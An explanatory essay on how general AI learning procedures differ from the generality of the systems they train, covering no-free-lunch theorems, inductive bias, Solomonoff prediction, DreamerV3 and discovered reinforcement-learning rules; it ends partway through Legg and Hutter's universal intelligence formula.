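# General learning procedures and general capabilities in AI

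## Learning procedures, training data and trained systems

In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind most current systems, engineers write a procedure that learns how to do a task from examples or from trial and error, instead of writing the instructions for the task themselves. Running the procedure produces a working program, called a trained system. The word "general" can describe either the procedure or the trained system. A learning procedure has *procedural generality* to the extent that it works on many kinds of problem without anyone redesigning it. A trained system has *capability generality* to the extent that it can perform many different tasks. A procedure and the system it produces often differ in how general they are. For example, the same procedure can produce one program that plays only Go and another that plays only chess. A procedure that trains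 a program only to predict the next word can produce one that translates, writes code and answers questions about contract law.

The *learning procedure*, or learner, consists of a network design, a training objective (the score that training should improve) and an update rule, which determines how the numbers inside the network change after each example. The *training data* are the examples. A system that learns by acting uses an *environment*, such as a game or a simulator, instead. The *trained system* consists of the learned numbers and the program that runs them. A *capability* is something a trained system can do to a stated standard under stated conditions. A *narrow system* is competent in one task or one small family of tasks.

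### Weights and the stages of training

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. A learned number called a *weight* sets the strength of each connection between two units. When the network makes a mistake during training, the update rule adjusts the weights to improve the output. Two networks with the same design can behave quite differently if training on different data has given them different weights.

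The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a large model into stages. The first, *pre-training*, takes the most computing power. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with a broad range of information.

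*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might take a model that already handles many subjects and train it on a collection of radiological images to make it better at reading them.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a system with rewards instead of examples to copy. The training process scores what the system does and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check on whether mathematics or code is correct. For a game-playing system, the score comes from the game, and the game environment limits what the system learns, much as a data set would. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could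 play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

The word "system" has more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The narrower sense (weights plus the program that runs them) is more useful for questions about what training produces. Engineers can extend what a product does by attaching a search tool after training, but attaching it involves no learning.

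### A worked example

A procedure small enough to run by hand shows how far the data alone can change the outcome. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce language models with it. Go through a sequence and count, for every symbol, which symbols come directly after it. To predict what follows a symbol x, look up the row for x and divide each count by the total of the row:

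P(y | x) = C(xy) / Σ C(xz), summing over every symbol z

Here C(xy) is the number of times y came right after x. Run the procedure on the string ABABABAB, which contains seven neighbouring pairs, and the counts are these:

| Symbol | then A | then B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 |

Run it on ABABCDCD, which also contains seven pairs:

| Symbol | then A | then B | then C | then D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
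| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learning procedure is the rule for counting and dividing, the training data is the string, and the trained system is the finished table plus the few lines of code that look things up in it. The counts serve the same function as the weights in a neural network.

Both systems predict B after A. The system trained on ABABCDCD predicts D after C. The system trained on ABABABAB has no row for C, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the system makes no prediction. The procedure was the same in both runs, so inspecting it would not have revealed which symbols either system could handle.

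Even in this example, breadth and quality on a given task are separate measurements, and the system with the wider range is worse at producing ABABABAB. When each system starts with the letter A and generates seven more letters, the one trained on ABABABAB reproduces its string every time. The one trained on ABABCDCD follows each B with A or C with equal probability, so it produces ABABABAB with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one time in eight.

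A better procedure can partly repair the missing row. Jurafsky and Martin describe add-one smoothing, which adds one to every count before dividing. If someone tells the procedure in advance that C and D exist, the system trained on ABABABAB will give each of the four letters a probability of 1/4 after C. These probabilities contain no information about C, and smoothing also makes the system worse at predicting what follows A, lowering the probability of B from 1 to 5/8. The same happens with real text, such as the textbook's collection of 9,332 spoken queries about restaurants, where smoothing cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

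A different repair would change the procedure's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a learner favours the rule "repeat whatever came two places back". That rule fits ABABABAB, and it also continues CDC with D, although the training string contained neither C nor D. The range of a trained system therefore depends on the procedure and the data together, and the counting example shows that it cannot be determined from the procedure alone.

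Jurafsky and Martin ran the counting procedure at a more realistic size, once on the works of Shakespeare (884,647 words) and once on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Although both texts are English, the sentences the two systems generated had nothing in common, and even short phrases hardly ever matched. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise training a model for legal documents on legal documents.

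### Learning and competence

Everyday language uses the word "intelligence" for both the ability to learn and the ability to perform. People call a child intelligent because she learns well, whatever she can or cannot do so far, and they call an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traces a confusion in the debate on advanced AI to this double meaning. The mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence in a similar way. Both definitions describe competence rather than the ability to learn.

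Learning and intelligence are hard to separate in people, so Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. She still solves hard problems, and nobody would stop calling her intelligent, although she no longer learns anything that lasts. This condition is common in AI, where each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. A system trained by reinforcement learning needs no reward after training, since the reward served only to shape its weights. Similarly, consulting the counting table does not change its counts.

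Drexler writes that AI systems "can act without learning, learn without acting", and acquire knowledge without instruction or study when an engineer copies weights into them. Many running copies can also supply experience to one central training process, which has no close parallel in human learning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers collecting user feedback after release and repeatedly fine-tuning a large model to keep it up to date without a new round of pre-training. This broadly fits the distinction between learning procedures and trained systems, since the developer's training process does the learning and produces a new version. The distinction is harder to apply when the trained system can itself learn, which Drexler treats as one more capability a system may have. A trained system could be used to build other systems. It would then be the product of one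 learning procedure and all or part of the learning procedure for the systems it built. "Learner" and "trained system" are therefore roles that the same software can fill.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report of the same name, Drexler (2018) contrasted "general learning" with "universal competence". He thought it very plausible that general learning algorithms would arrive, but said that such an algorithm doesn't determine what people train it to do. He asked what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would regard them as one task. Language models have weakened this doubt somewhat, because predicting text is a single objective that covers chemistry and Greek, though not robot control. His underlying point still holds, because those models learned chemistry from training data that included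 it.

### Process and artifact

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet explains why the distinction is easy to miss. No one is born knowing chess, so we can safely infer that a person who plays it well learned it, using an ability that would serve for many other things. We cannot infer this about a machine that reached the same level in another way. People who do so are, in his terms, confusing the process of intelligence with the artifact that the process produces, because in humans the two come together.

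Computer chess researchers made the mistake in good faith. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess requires of human players: planning, evaluation, search and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need these too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but according to Chollet, neither the program nor the knowledge gained from building it could be applied to anything other than similar board games. The engineers had used their own general ability to build a program that did not have it.

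The writer Pamela McCorduck recorded a well-known complaint that whenever a computer manages something difficult, critics move the goalposts and say it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a chess program with the ability that created it. His reply doesn't let critics dismiss every achievement, because he also says what would count as intelligence, which is acquiring skill across a broad range of tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew beforehand. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a later version of this contrast from a talk, which compares skill to traveling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

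Chollet and Drexler make nearly the same distinction but would use the word "intelligent" differently. For Chollet, a hand-written program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. Drexler calls a scientist who cannot form new memories intelligent. This disagreement over the word does not affect any facts about learning procedures or trained systems.

Chollet connects his distinction with an older one between the views of two founders of the field. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of getting machines to do things that would take intelligence if people did them. Chollet contrasts this with a definition from John McCarthy, in which AI is about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". That wording is a later scholar's paraphrase, and McCarthy's own definition, which *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes, is just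 "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines".

McCarthy's writing supports the aim that Chollet attributes to him. In his lecture draft *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), he accepted that programs for chess or theorem proving are worthwhile, and called for attention to a general AI that could tackle any problem a human can. That goal calls for a broad system but doesn't specify how to build one. In a later paper, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) said the key problem was to find a language for putting common-sense knowledge into a general database. He hoped to reach capability generality largely by writing knowledge down, so the contrast with Minsky is not between learning and hand-building.

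### The four combinations

Procedures and systems can each be general or not, so there are four combinations. In the table, "special-purpose" covers any method tailored to one problem, including solutions that engineers write themselves without any learning.

| | Narrow system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|
| **General procedure** | AlphaZero, after training on Go | GPT-5, a language model |
| **Special-purpose procedure** | Deep Blue | No clear example; McCarthy's common-sense database was a proposal for one |

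The entries are matters of degree. GPT-5 belongs in the top row because the transformer, the network design behind such models, has also brought large gains in image and speech recognition. Whether a system counts as narrow depends on how finely one divides up tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some predictors of molecular structure as general-purpose AI because a model for protein structure can also help predict protein interactions and design certain peptides. Someone comparing the same model with a chatbot would call it narrow.

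The bottom right cell is hard to fill, although the definitions allow it. Much of the early field tried to fill it. Chollet recalls a time when researchers widely believed that they would solve the problem of intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as databases. The obstacle is the labour involved, because when engineers build each competence by hand, every new task takes them about as much thought as the last one. They could put a thousand such programs behind one menu and call the bundle a single broad system, but it could do only the tasks they had programmed, just as a chatbot with prepared replies can answer only the questions its author foresaw.

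Chollet quotes the computer scientist R. M. Friedberg, who remarked in 1958 that if a machine is to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either reduce those activities to a science exact enough to tell the machine precisely what to do, or develop a machine that can manage without being told. Engineers could supply sufficiently exact instructions for chess, but nobody has managed it for ordinary conversation. Since the resurgence of machine learning in the 1980s, most of the field has worked on Friedberg's second option.

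## What makes a learning procedure general

A machine that can manage without exact instructions needs a way of learning that works on more than one problem. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, called for a single algorithm that can adapt to different situations and hardware, and wrote that no truly general agent yet existed outside theory. Whether he was right depends on which of four demands one makes of the algorithm, and a procedure can meet any one of them but fail the next. The first concerns which functions it can represent, regardless of how it arrives at them (*expressive range*). The second is that it eventually finds the right answer, given unlimited data (*learning in the limit*). A more practical demand is that people can apply it to a new problem as it stands (*reuse without redesign*), and a stricter one is that it needs little data for each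 new problem (*efficiency*).

### Expressive range

Around 1989, several mathematicians proved different forms of the *universal approximation theorem*. It states that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, to within any margin of error, if the layer has enough units and the weights are set suitably. With one input, one unit can switch on at some point along the line and another can cancel it a little further on, which leaves a bump. Enough narrow bumps side by side can approximate any continuous curve, much as the bars of a histogram do.

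The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or guarantee that training on a limited set of examples will do so. *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters* mentions the theorem as a reason to use neural networks for complex decisions, and compares several learning algorithms on its navigation problem. If the range of functions a network can represent determined what it learns, there would be little difference to compare between the algorithms.

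*Turing-completeness* is a similar property of computing systems. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited memory and time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has appealed to Turing machines in arguing that human intelligence is general. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, so a champion chess program can be written in any of them, but the language does not supply that program. Transformers as built in practice are not Turing-complete, so by this measure alone they are less general than BASIC. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input and can take in only a finite stretch of text. Letting it write out intermediate steps does not remove the second limit.

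A learning procedure that can represent any function may still fail to generalize. A lookup table, for example, can store every labelled example it receives and answer "no" to everything else. Over a finite set of inputs, it can represent any yes/no function, but it learns nothing about inputs it has not seen. Neural networks can behave in much the same way. Goldblum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an image network fitted photographs with random labels, which could not help it classify new photographs. Networks of this kind do classify new photographs well when trained on correct labels, so something besides the range of functions they can represent must explain the difference.

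### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published a theorem in the 1990s that seems to rule out general learning altogether. Take a finite set of inputs, each with a yes/no label, and a training sample that leaves out at least one input. Let A be any learning procedure, S the sample with its labels, and err(A, S, f) the share of wrong answers that A gives on the inputs outside S when the true labelling is f. Then

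average of err(A, S, f) over all possible f = 1/2

where every labelling f counts equally. The result holds for every procedure A, including one that tosses a coin.

With three inputs, a, b and c, there are eight possible functions:

| Function | a | b | c | Fits "a is yes, b is no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | ✓ |
| 4 | yes | no | no | ✓ |
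| 5 | no | yes | yes | |
| 6 | no | yes | no | |
| 7 | no | no | yes | |
| 8 | no | no | no | |

Suppose the learner sees that a is "yes" and b is "no". Functions 3 and 4 remain, and they disagree about c. Guessing "yes" is right under function 3 and wrong under function 4, and guessing "no" does the reverse, so either guess is right half the time on average. The other three pairs of labels for a and b also leave two functions that disagree about c, so the average over all eight functions is one half.

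Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which a learner predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Across all eight histories, an algorithm that predicts a bad breakfast after two bad ones therefore has no advantage over one that predicts a good breakfast.

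These results depend on giving all functions equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each label was decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. The labels already seen then carry no information about the rest. If the first 999,999 of a million inputs were all labelled "yes", the last would still be equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform average in effect assumes that learning is impossible, and they reject Wolpert's reading that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, gives the same diagnosis.

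Mathematicians have worked out exactly when such a result holds for the related problem of searching for a function's best value. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods perform equally on a finite set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which input gets which value always produces another function in the set. A set of real landscapes is not closed in this way, because shuffling the heights of a landscape produces a jumble of spikes. Igel and Toussaint report that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that the problems people care about are unlikely to form one.

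The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves another no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns a single task rather than an average over tasks. For any learner, there is some task that a perfect rule exists for but on which the learner has at least a 10% chance of an error rate of at least 10%. The proof uses a set of inputs large enough that the sample covers at most half of it. On the unseen inputs, a learner facing random labels is wrong half the time on average, so its average error over all labellings is at least a quarter. Some labelling must therefore give an expected error at least that high. In the three-input example, the learner that guesses "yes" gets function 4 wrong, while one that guesses "no" gets it right.

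### Inductive bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude more modestly from the theorems that no procedure working from data alone can succeed everywhere. The labels of a and b do not determine the label of c, so any procedure that predicts it must have some inductive bias. The procedure might assume that similar inputs have similar labels, or that a pattern in a photograph means the same thing wherever it appears. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes this in terms of alignment, where how well a learner does on new inputs depends on how closely its assumptions match the real-world distribution of functions.

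A learning method's bias can come from the user instead of the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning here a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One such method chooses the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Learning theory can guarantee that, with enough data and a suitably limited set of candidates, the chosen rule will do about as well as the best one in the set. But if no candidate is any good, the chosen rule won't be either. A procedure can therefore look extremely general even though someone fits it to each problem by hand when choosing the candidates.

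### Simple data and simple functions

Researchers have often cited the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to design a specialized learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the data people want to learn from do not resemble a random draw from all functions, and that neural networks have a bias that suits such data.

Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs the data. A million alternating As and Bs have a very short program, while a million random letters almost certainly have none much shorter than the sequence itself. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. A uniform average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless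 ones. Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the labels are random and the data set is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the data it has seen.

To test whether real labels are simpler than that, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress them. A standard coding method can store a label in log₂(1/p) bits if the network gave that label a probability of p. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 10,000 yes/no questions. The answers then take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000, plus the space needed to store the network. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the networks too and included their size in the total. The total was still well below the labels' original size for most of the tables they tried and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,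 two standard collections of small photographs, a result that random labels would almost never give.

They then trained an image network to predict labels from tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures were no help. It still did well, and a bound that uses only the size of the compressed network and its training errors accounted for most of its performance on new data. This is the paper's best evidence that a learner designed for one field can have a bias useful in quite different ones.

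Goldblum and colleagues tested the preference for simplicity more directly in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formula became longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller ones did. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. These networks produced simple, repetitive sequences of zeros and ones far more often than chance would, so part of the preference was present before training, and training strengthened it.

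Goldblum and colleagues' last experiments concern the choice of learner. Engineers usually pick small networks for small data sets and large networks for large ones. GoogLeNet, a small image network, beats the larger ViT-B/16 on the CIFAR photographs, but ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. The researchers trained both, added their outputs together in adjustable proportions, and penalized reliance on the larger one. The combination performed well on both small and large data sets without anyone choosing between the networks. They also calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million candidate models by testing each on 20,000 held-out examples. With a probability above 99%, the winner's score on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score.

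This is a convincing answer to the claim that every problem needs its own learner. The theorem remains true, and Goldblum and colleagues do not dispute it. Their networks succeed because real data happen to fit the networks' inductive bias. The evidence about real data also comes from published datasets, and people seldom publish a table whose columns have nothing to do with its labels. The experiments therefore show that much of what people try to learn is learnable, but they cannot show how much of the world is.

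Something simple can also be hard or impossible to learn in practice. A modern cipher is a short program, but if it is secure, no feasible learner can predict its output from examples better than chance. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems, where a solution contains smaller copies of itself, or learned shortcuts that didn't work on new cases. A bias that suits many problems makes a procedure easier to reuse, but the systems it produces may still be narrow. Each of Goldblum and colleagues' image networks, for example, learned only one table.

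### Learning in the limit

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that takes the preference for simplicity as far as it can go. It considers every possible program as an explanation of the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. For a sequence x of zeros and ones,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over every program p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, and the sum leaves out copies of a program that merely add unused bits at the end. The probability that the next digit is b is then M(xb) / M(x).

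Suppose the sequence so far is 010101, and only two programs produce it. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless ones. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−20), so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program drops out of the sum and the predictor relies entirely on the longer one. The real calculation includes infinitely many programs but works the same way.

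Solomonoff proved that this predictor goes wrong only to a limited extent on any source that a program could describe. Let μ be the true probabilities and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes them. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to the digit 1 and the true probability, and square it. Then

expected total of the squared differences, over an endless sequence ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

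up to a constant that depends on the programming language. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01, so the expected number of such predictions is below 34,700, however long the sequence runs. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* makes clear, the complexity in the bound is that of the source and not of the data. A fair coin produces data that nobody can compress, but the coin itself takes very few bits to describe, and M soon learns to give each side a probability of about one half.

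This guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because M gives some sequences far more weight than others. This inductive bias depends partly on the choice of programming language. A language with a one-bit command for "print 010101, then ones" would reverse the example above. Switching languages changes the complexity of any source by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters over an endless sequence, but it can determine the predictions over a short one.

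Nobody can build the predictor, because calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs produce x. Some programs run forever without printing anything further, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell these apart from programs that are merely slow. Running all programs for longer gives better approximations to M(x), but there is no way to tell how close they are. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff showed that any predictor with this guarantee must be incomputable.

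For every predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable source that it always predicts wrongly. The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. Given the predictor's code, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and then prints the digit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor is therefore wrong at every step. Solomonoff's predictor, M, would learn this source, because the program is only slightly longer than the predictor it contains. Despite this limit on computable predictors, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate M on simple sources.

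Some computable learners have weaker guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited data. The nearest-neighbour method classifies a new case by a vote among the most similar cases in its memory. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if the number of neighbours consulted grows without limit, but more slowly than the amount of data, the error approaches the lowest that any method could achieve, whatever the source of the data. The theorem does not bound how much data this takes, and for any fixed amount, there is some source on which the method does little better than guessing. The guarantee may therefore be of little use to an engineer with a particular problem and a limited budget.

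### Reuse without redesign

Engineers usually have to adapt a reinforcement-learning algorithm to each new kind of problem. Much of this work is tuning *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, such as how much each mistake should change the weights. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present DreamerV3, an algorithm designed to remove that work. They ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same hyperparameters.

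Dreamer trains three networks at once. The *world model* condenses what the agent observes and learns to predict what each action would lead to, including the reward. The *actor* chooses actions, and practises inside the world model by imagining what would happen over the next 16 steps. The *critic* estimates how much reward would follow after that. A separate set of techniques keeps the training stable when problems differ in scale. One game may award a single point for success and another 10,000, and a setting that suits the first can wreck training on the second. Dreamer compresses such numbers with the function

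symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 10,000 into about 9.2. It also rescales the total rewards in each task to roughly the same range, so that the agent explores to a sensible degree whether rewards are large or small.

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with algorithms that other researchers had tuned for particular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Data allowed | Result for Dreamer |
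|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 video games | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| ProcGen | 16 games with randomised levels | 50 million frames | Beat PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab | 30 tasks in three-dimensional spaces | 100 million frames | Beat IMPALA and R2D2+, which used ten times the data |
| Atari100k | 26 Atari games | 400,000 frames | Beat all the rivals except EfficientZero, the record holder |
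| Robot control from body sensors | 20 simulated tasks | 1 million steps | Matched DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
| Robot control from images | The same 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Beat DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |

Dreamer also set a record on BSuite, a collection of 23 small environments that test abilities such as memory and exploration. It beat PPO, a widely used algorithm, on every benchmark. Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO with a single set of hyperparameters.

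The eighth benchmark was the video game Minecraft, where obtaining a diamond requires finding or making a chain of 12 items. Earlier systems had needed recordings of human play or a planned sequence of lessons. Dreamer used neither and found diamonds within 100 million steps in every training run. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper on a modified version of the algorithm, reports that Dreamer solves the diamond task only occasionally. Both can be true because a training run counts as a success if the agent finds a diamond in even one of its thousands of attempts.

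"A single configuration" also needs some qualification. Hafner and colleagues set the amount of training per observation to suit each benchmark's data budget, and used different types of input network for images and lists of numbers. In Minecraft, they followed earlier researchers in making blocks break faster, because breaking a block otherwise requires holding a button down for hundreds of steps, which an agent that acts partly at random would almost never do. These adjustments are small compared with the usual redesign. When the team removed the stabilising techniques one at a time, each proved critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. Dreamer's range therefore came from a collection of fixes for the different ways training can fail, rather than from one insight that works everywhere.

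Each run of Dreamer also starts from scratch, so the agent that finds diamonds in Minecraft has learned nothing about Atari. Hafner and colleagues leave training a single world model across several domains to future work. Dreamer is among the clearest examples of a procedure that works on very different problems but produces a separate narrow system for each.

People designed every part of Dreamer's update rule, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a rule that a machine discovered. An ordinary update rule is a formula written by a person. DQN's formula, for example, moves the agent's estimate of future reward towards the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of the situation it is now in. Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network, the *meta-network*, which takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent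 should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment. The discovery process then calculates which changes to the meta-network would have made the agents more successful, applies them, and repeats. After discovery, the rule stays fixed, and people can use it to train new agents.

Oh and colleagues tested the rule's generality in environments they had not used to discover it. They discovered a first version, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen and DMLab. They then added those 46 environments to the original 57 to discover Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules performed well in unfamiliar environments with quite different observations and actions, that the approach matched or beat the best existing algorithms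 on several benchmarks, and that a larger and more varied set of environments produced better rules.

An independent test gave a more mixed result. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the published Disco103 rule to train small agents on six tasks, for 4 million steps each, and compared it with DQN. He also tried to discover a rule of his own, GREMLIN, from 16 artificial games whose workings he had generated at random. The scores are averages over five agents, and higher is better:

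| Task | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

Disco103 trailed a much older, human-designed rule on four of six tasks. Four of the six tasks were Atari games from its discovery set, but here the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. The test was small and put Disco103 at a disadvantage, because Oh and colleagues had trained much larger agents for 200 million steps. It still shows that a rule can transfer to new conditions, in that agents learn something with it, even if it isn't the best choice there.

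GREMLIN's results suggest that a discovered rule depends on the environments it came from. On four artificial games that Gaspard had held back, it covered on average 96% of the distance between random play and DQN, but it lost to DQN on all six human-designed tasks. His artificial games gave a reward at every step and lasted exactly 128 steps, whereas an Acrobot agent has to build up momentum before any of its actions are rewarded. Gaspard can't yet tell whether a wider range of games or simply more training would let GREMLIN match DQN on the human-designed tasks. Either way, the no-free-lunch theorem still applies when a machine designs the rule, because the discovered rule also has an inductive bias, which it acquires from the environments used to discover it.

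### What each new problem costs

Two procedures may both work on a hundred problems, even if one needs a thousand times as much data for each. This difference is one of *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is the amount of new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

Inductive bias has a large effect on how many examples a learner needs. If each input consists of 20 yes/no features, there are 2^20 possible inputs, a little over a million. A learner that treats every labelling as equally likely must see them all, because one input's label gives no information about another's. If the learner instead assumes that the answer depends on just one feature, either directly or in reverse, only 40 candidate rules remain. Each well-chosen example can eliminate half of them, so six examples are enough to find the right one. But if the answer depends on two features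 together, this learner will never find the correct rule, however many examples it sees.

The amount of experience used to train an agent can vary widely even within one procedure, Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues allowed it 400,000 frames per game on one Atari benchmark, about two hours of play, and 200 million on the other. The Minecraft runs took 100 million steps, which they put at about 100 days of game time, whereas an experienced human player finds a diamond in about 20 minutes. The experience needed also depends on network size. When they increased the size of Dreamer's networks from 12 million to 400 million weights, it scored higher and needed less experience to learn a task.

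*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* compares artificial agents with people more directly. Its human participants played Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft that none of them had seen before, for up to 20 minutes. Children took about 1,300 actions on average and adults about 2,700. The agents trained for a million steps, about 370 times the adult average. These figures measure how much experience each group had, not how much it needed to reach the same level, because the people had no set goal and could not see a score.

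People also arrived with years of practice at seeing, moving around and using tools, while the agents started from nothing. A similar problem arises with discovered learning rules, which bring earlier experience to every new task. By Gaspard's account, Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play across the Atari games to reach its best form, and discovering Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. The measured efficiency of these rules therefore depends heavily on whether one counts only the steps that a new agent takes in a new game or also includes a share of the rules' discovery.

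## What makes a trained system's capabilities general

When people call a trained system general, they are describing the capabilities it gained from training, not how much training each one took. They can mean at least four things. *Breadth* is how many different tasks the system can do, and *level* is how well it does them. *Generalisation* is how far a task can depart from the training data before the system fails. *Adaptability* is how quickly the system gains skills it doesn't yet have.

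A system can be strong in one of level, breadth and generalisation but weak in another. Deep Blue played chess at the highest level but had almost no breadth. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes the reverse, a hypothetical assistant that can do a wide range of things but only simple ones. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 at a high level but generalised poorly even within that game. It beat top players, but according to Chollet, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days when OpenAI let the public play against it.

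A system can also perform a task well without being able to adapt when the task changes. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

Breadth is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on how one counts tasks. Adding a pair of two-digit numbers is one task, or 8,100 tasks if each ordered pair counts separately. Any measure of breadth therefore needs a list of tasks and a weight for each.

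### One score over every environment

Legg and Hutter chose about the longest list possible. Their tasks are *environments*, which receive actions from an agent and send back observations and rewards. A game of chess fits this description, and so does a job. They include every environment that a computer program could describe, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1, and give simple environments more weight:

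Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every such environment μ

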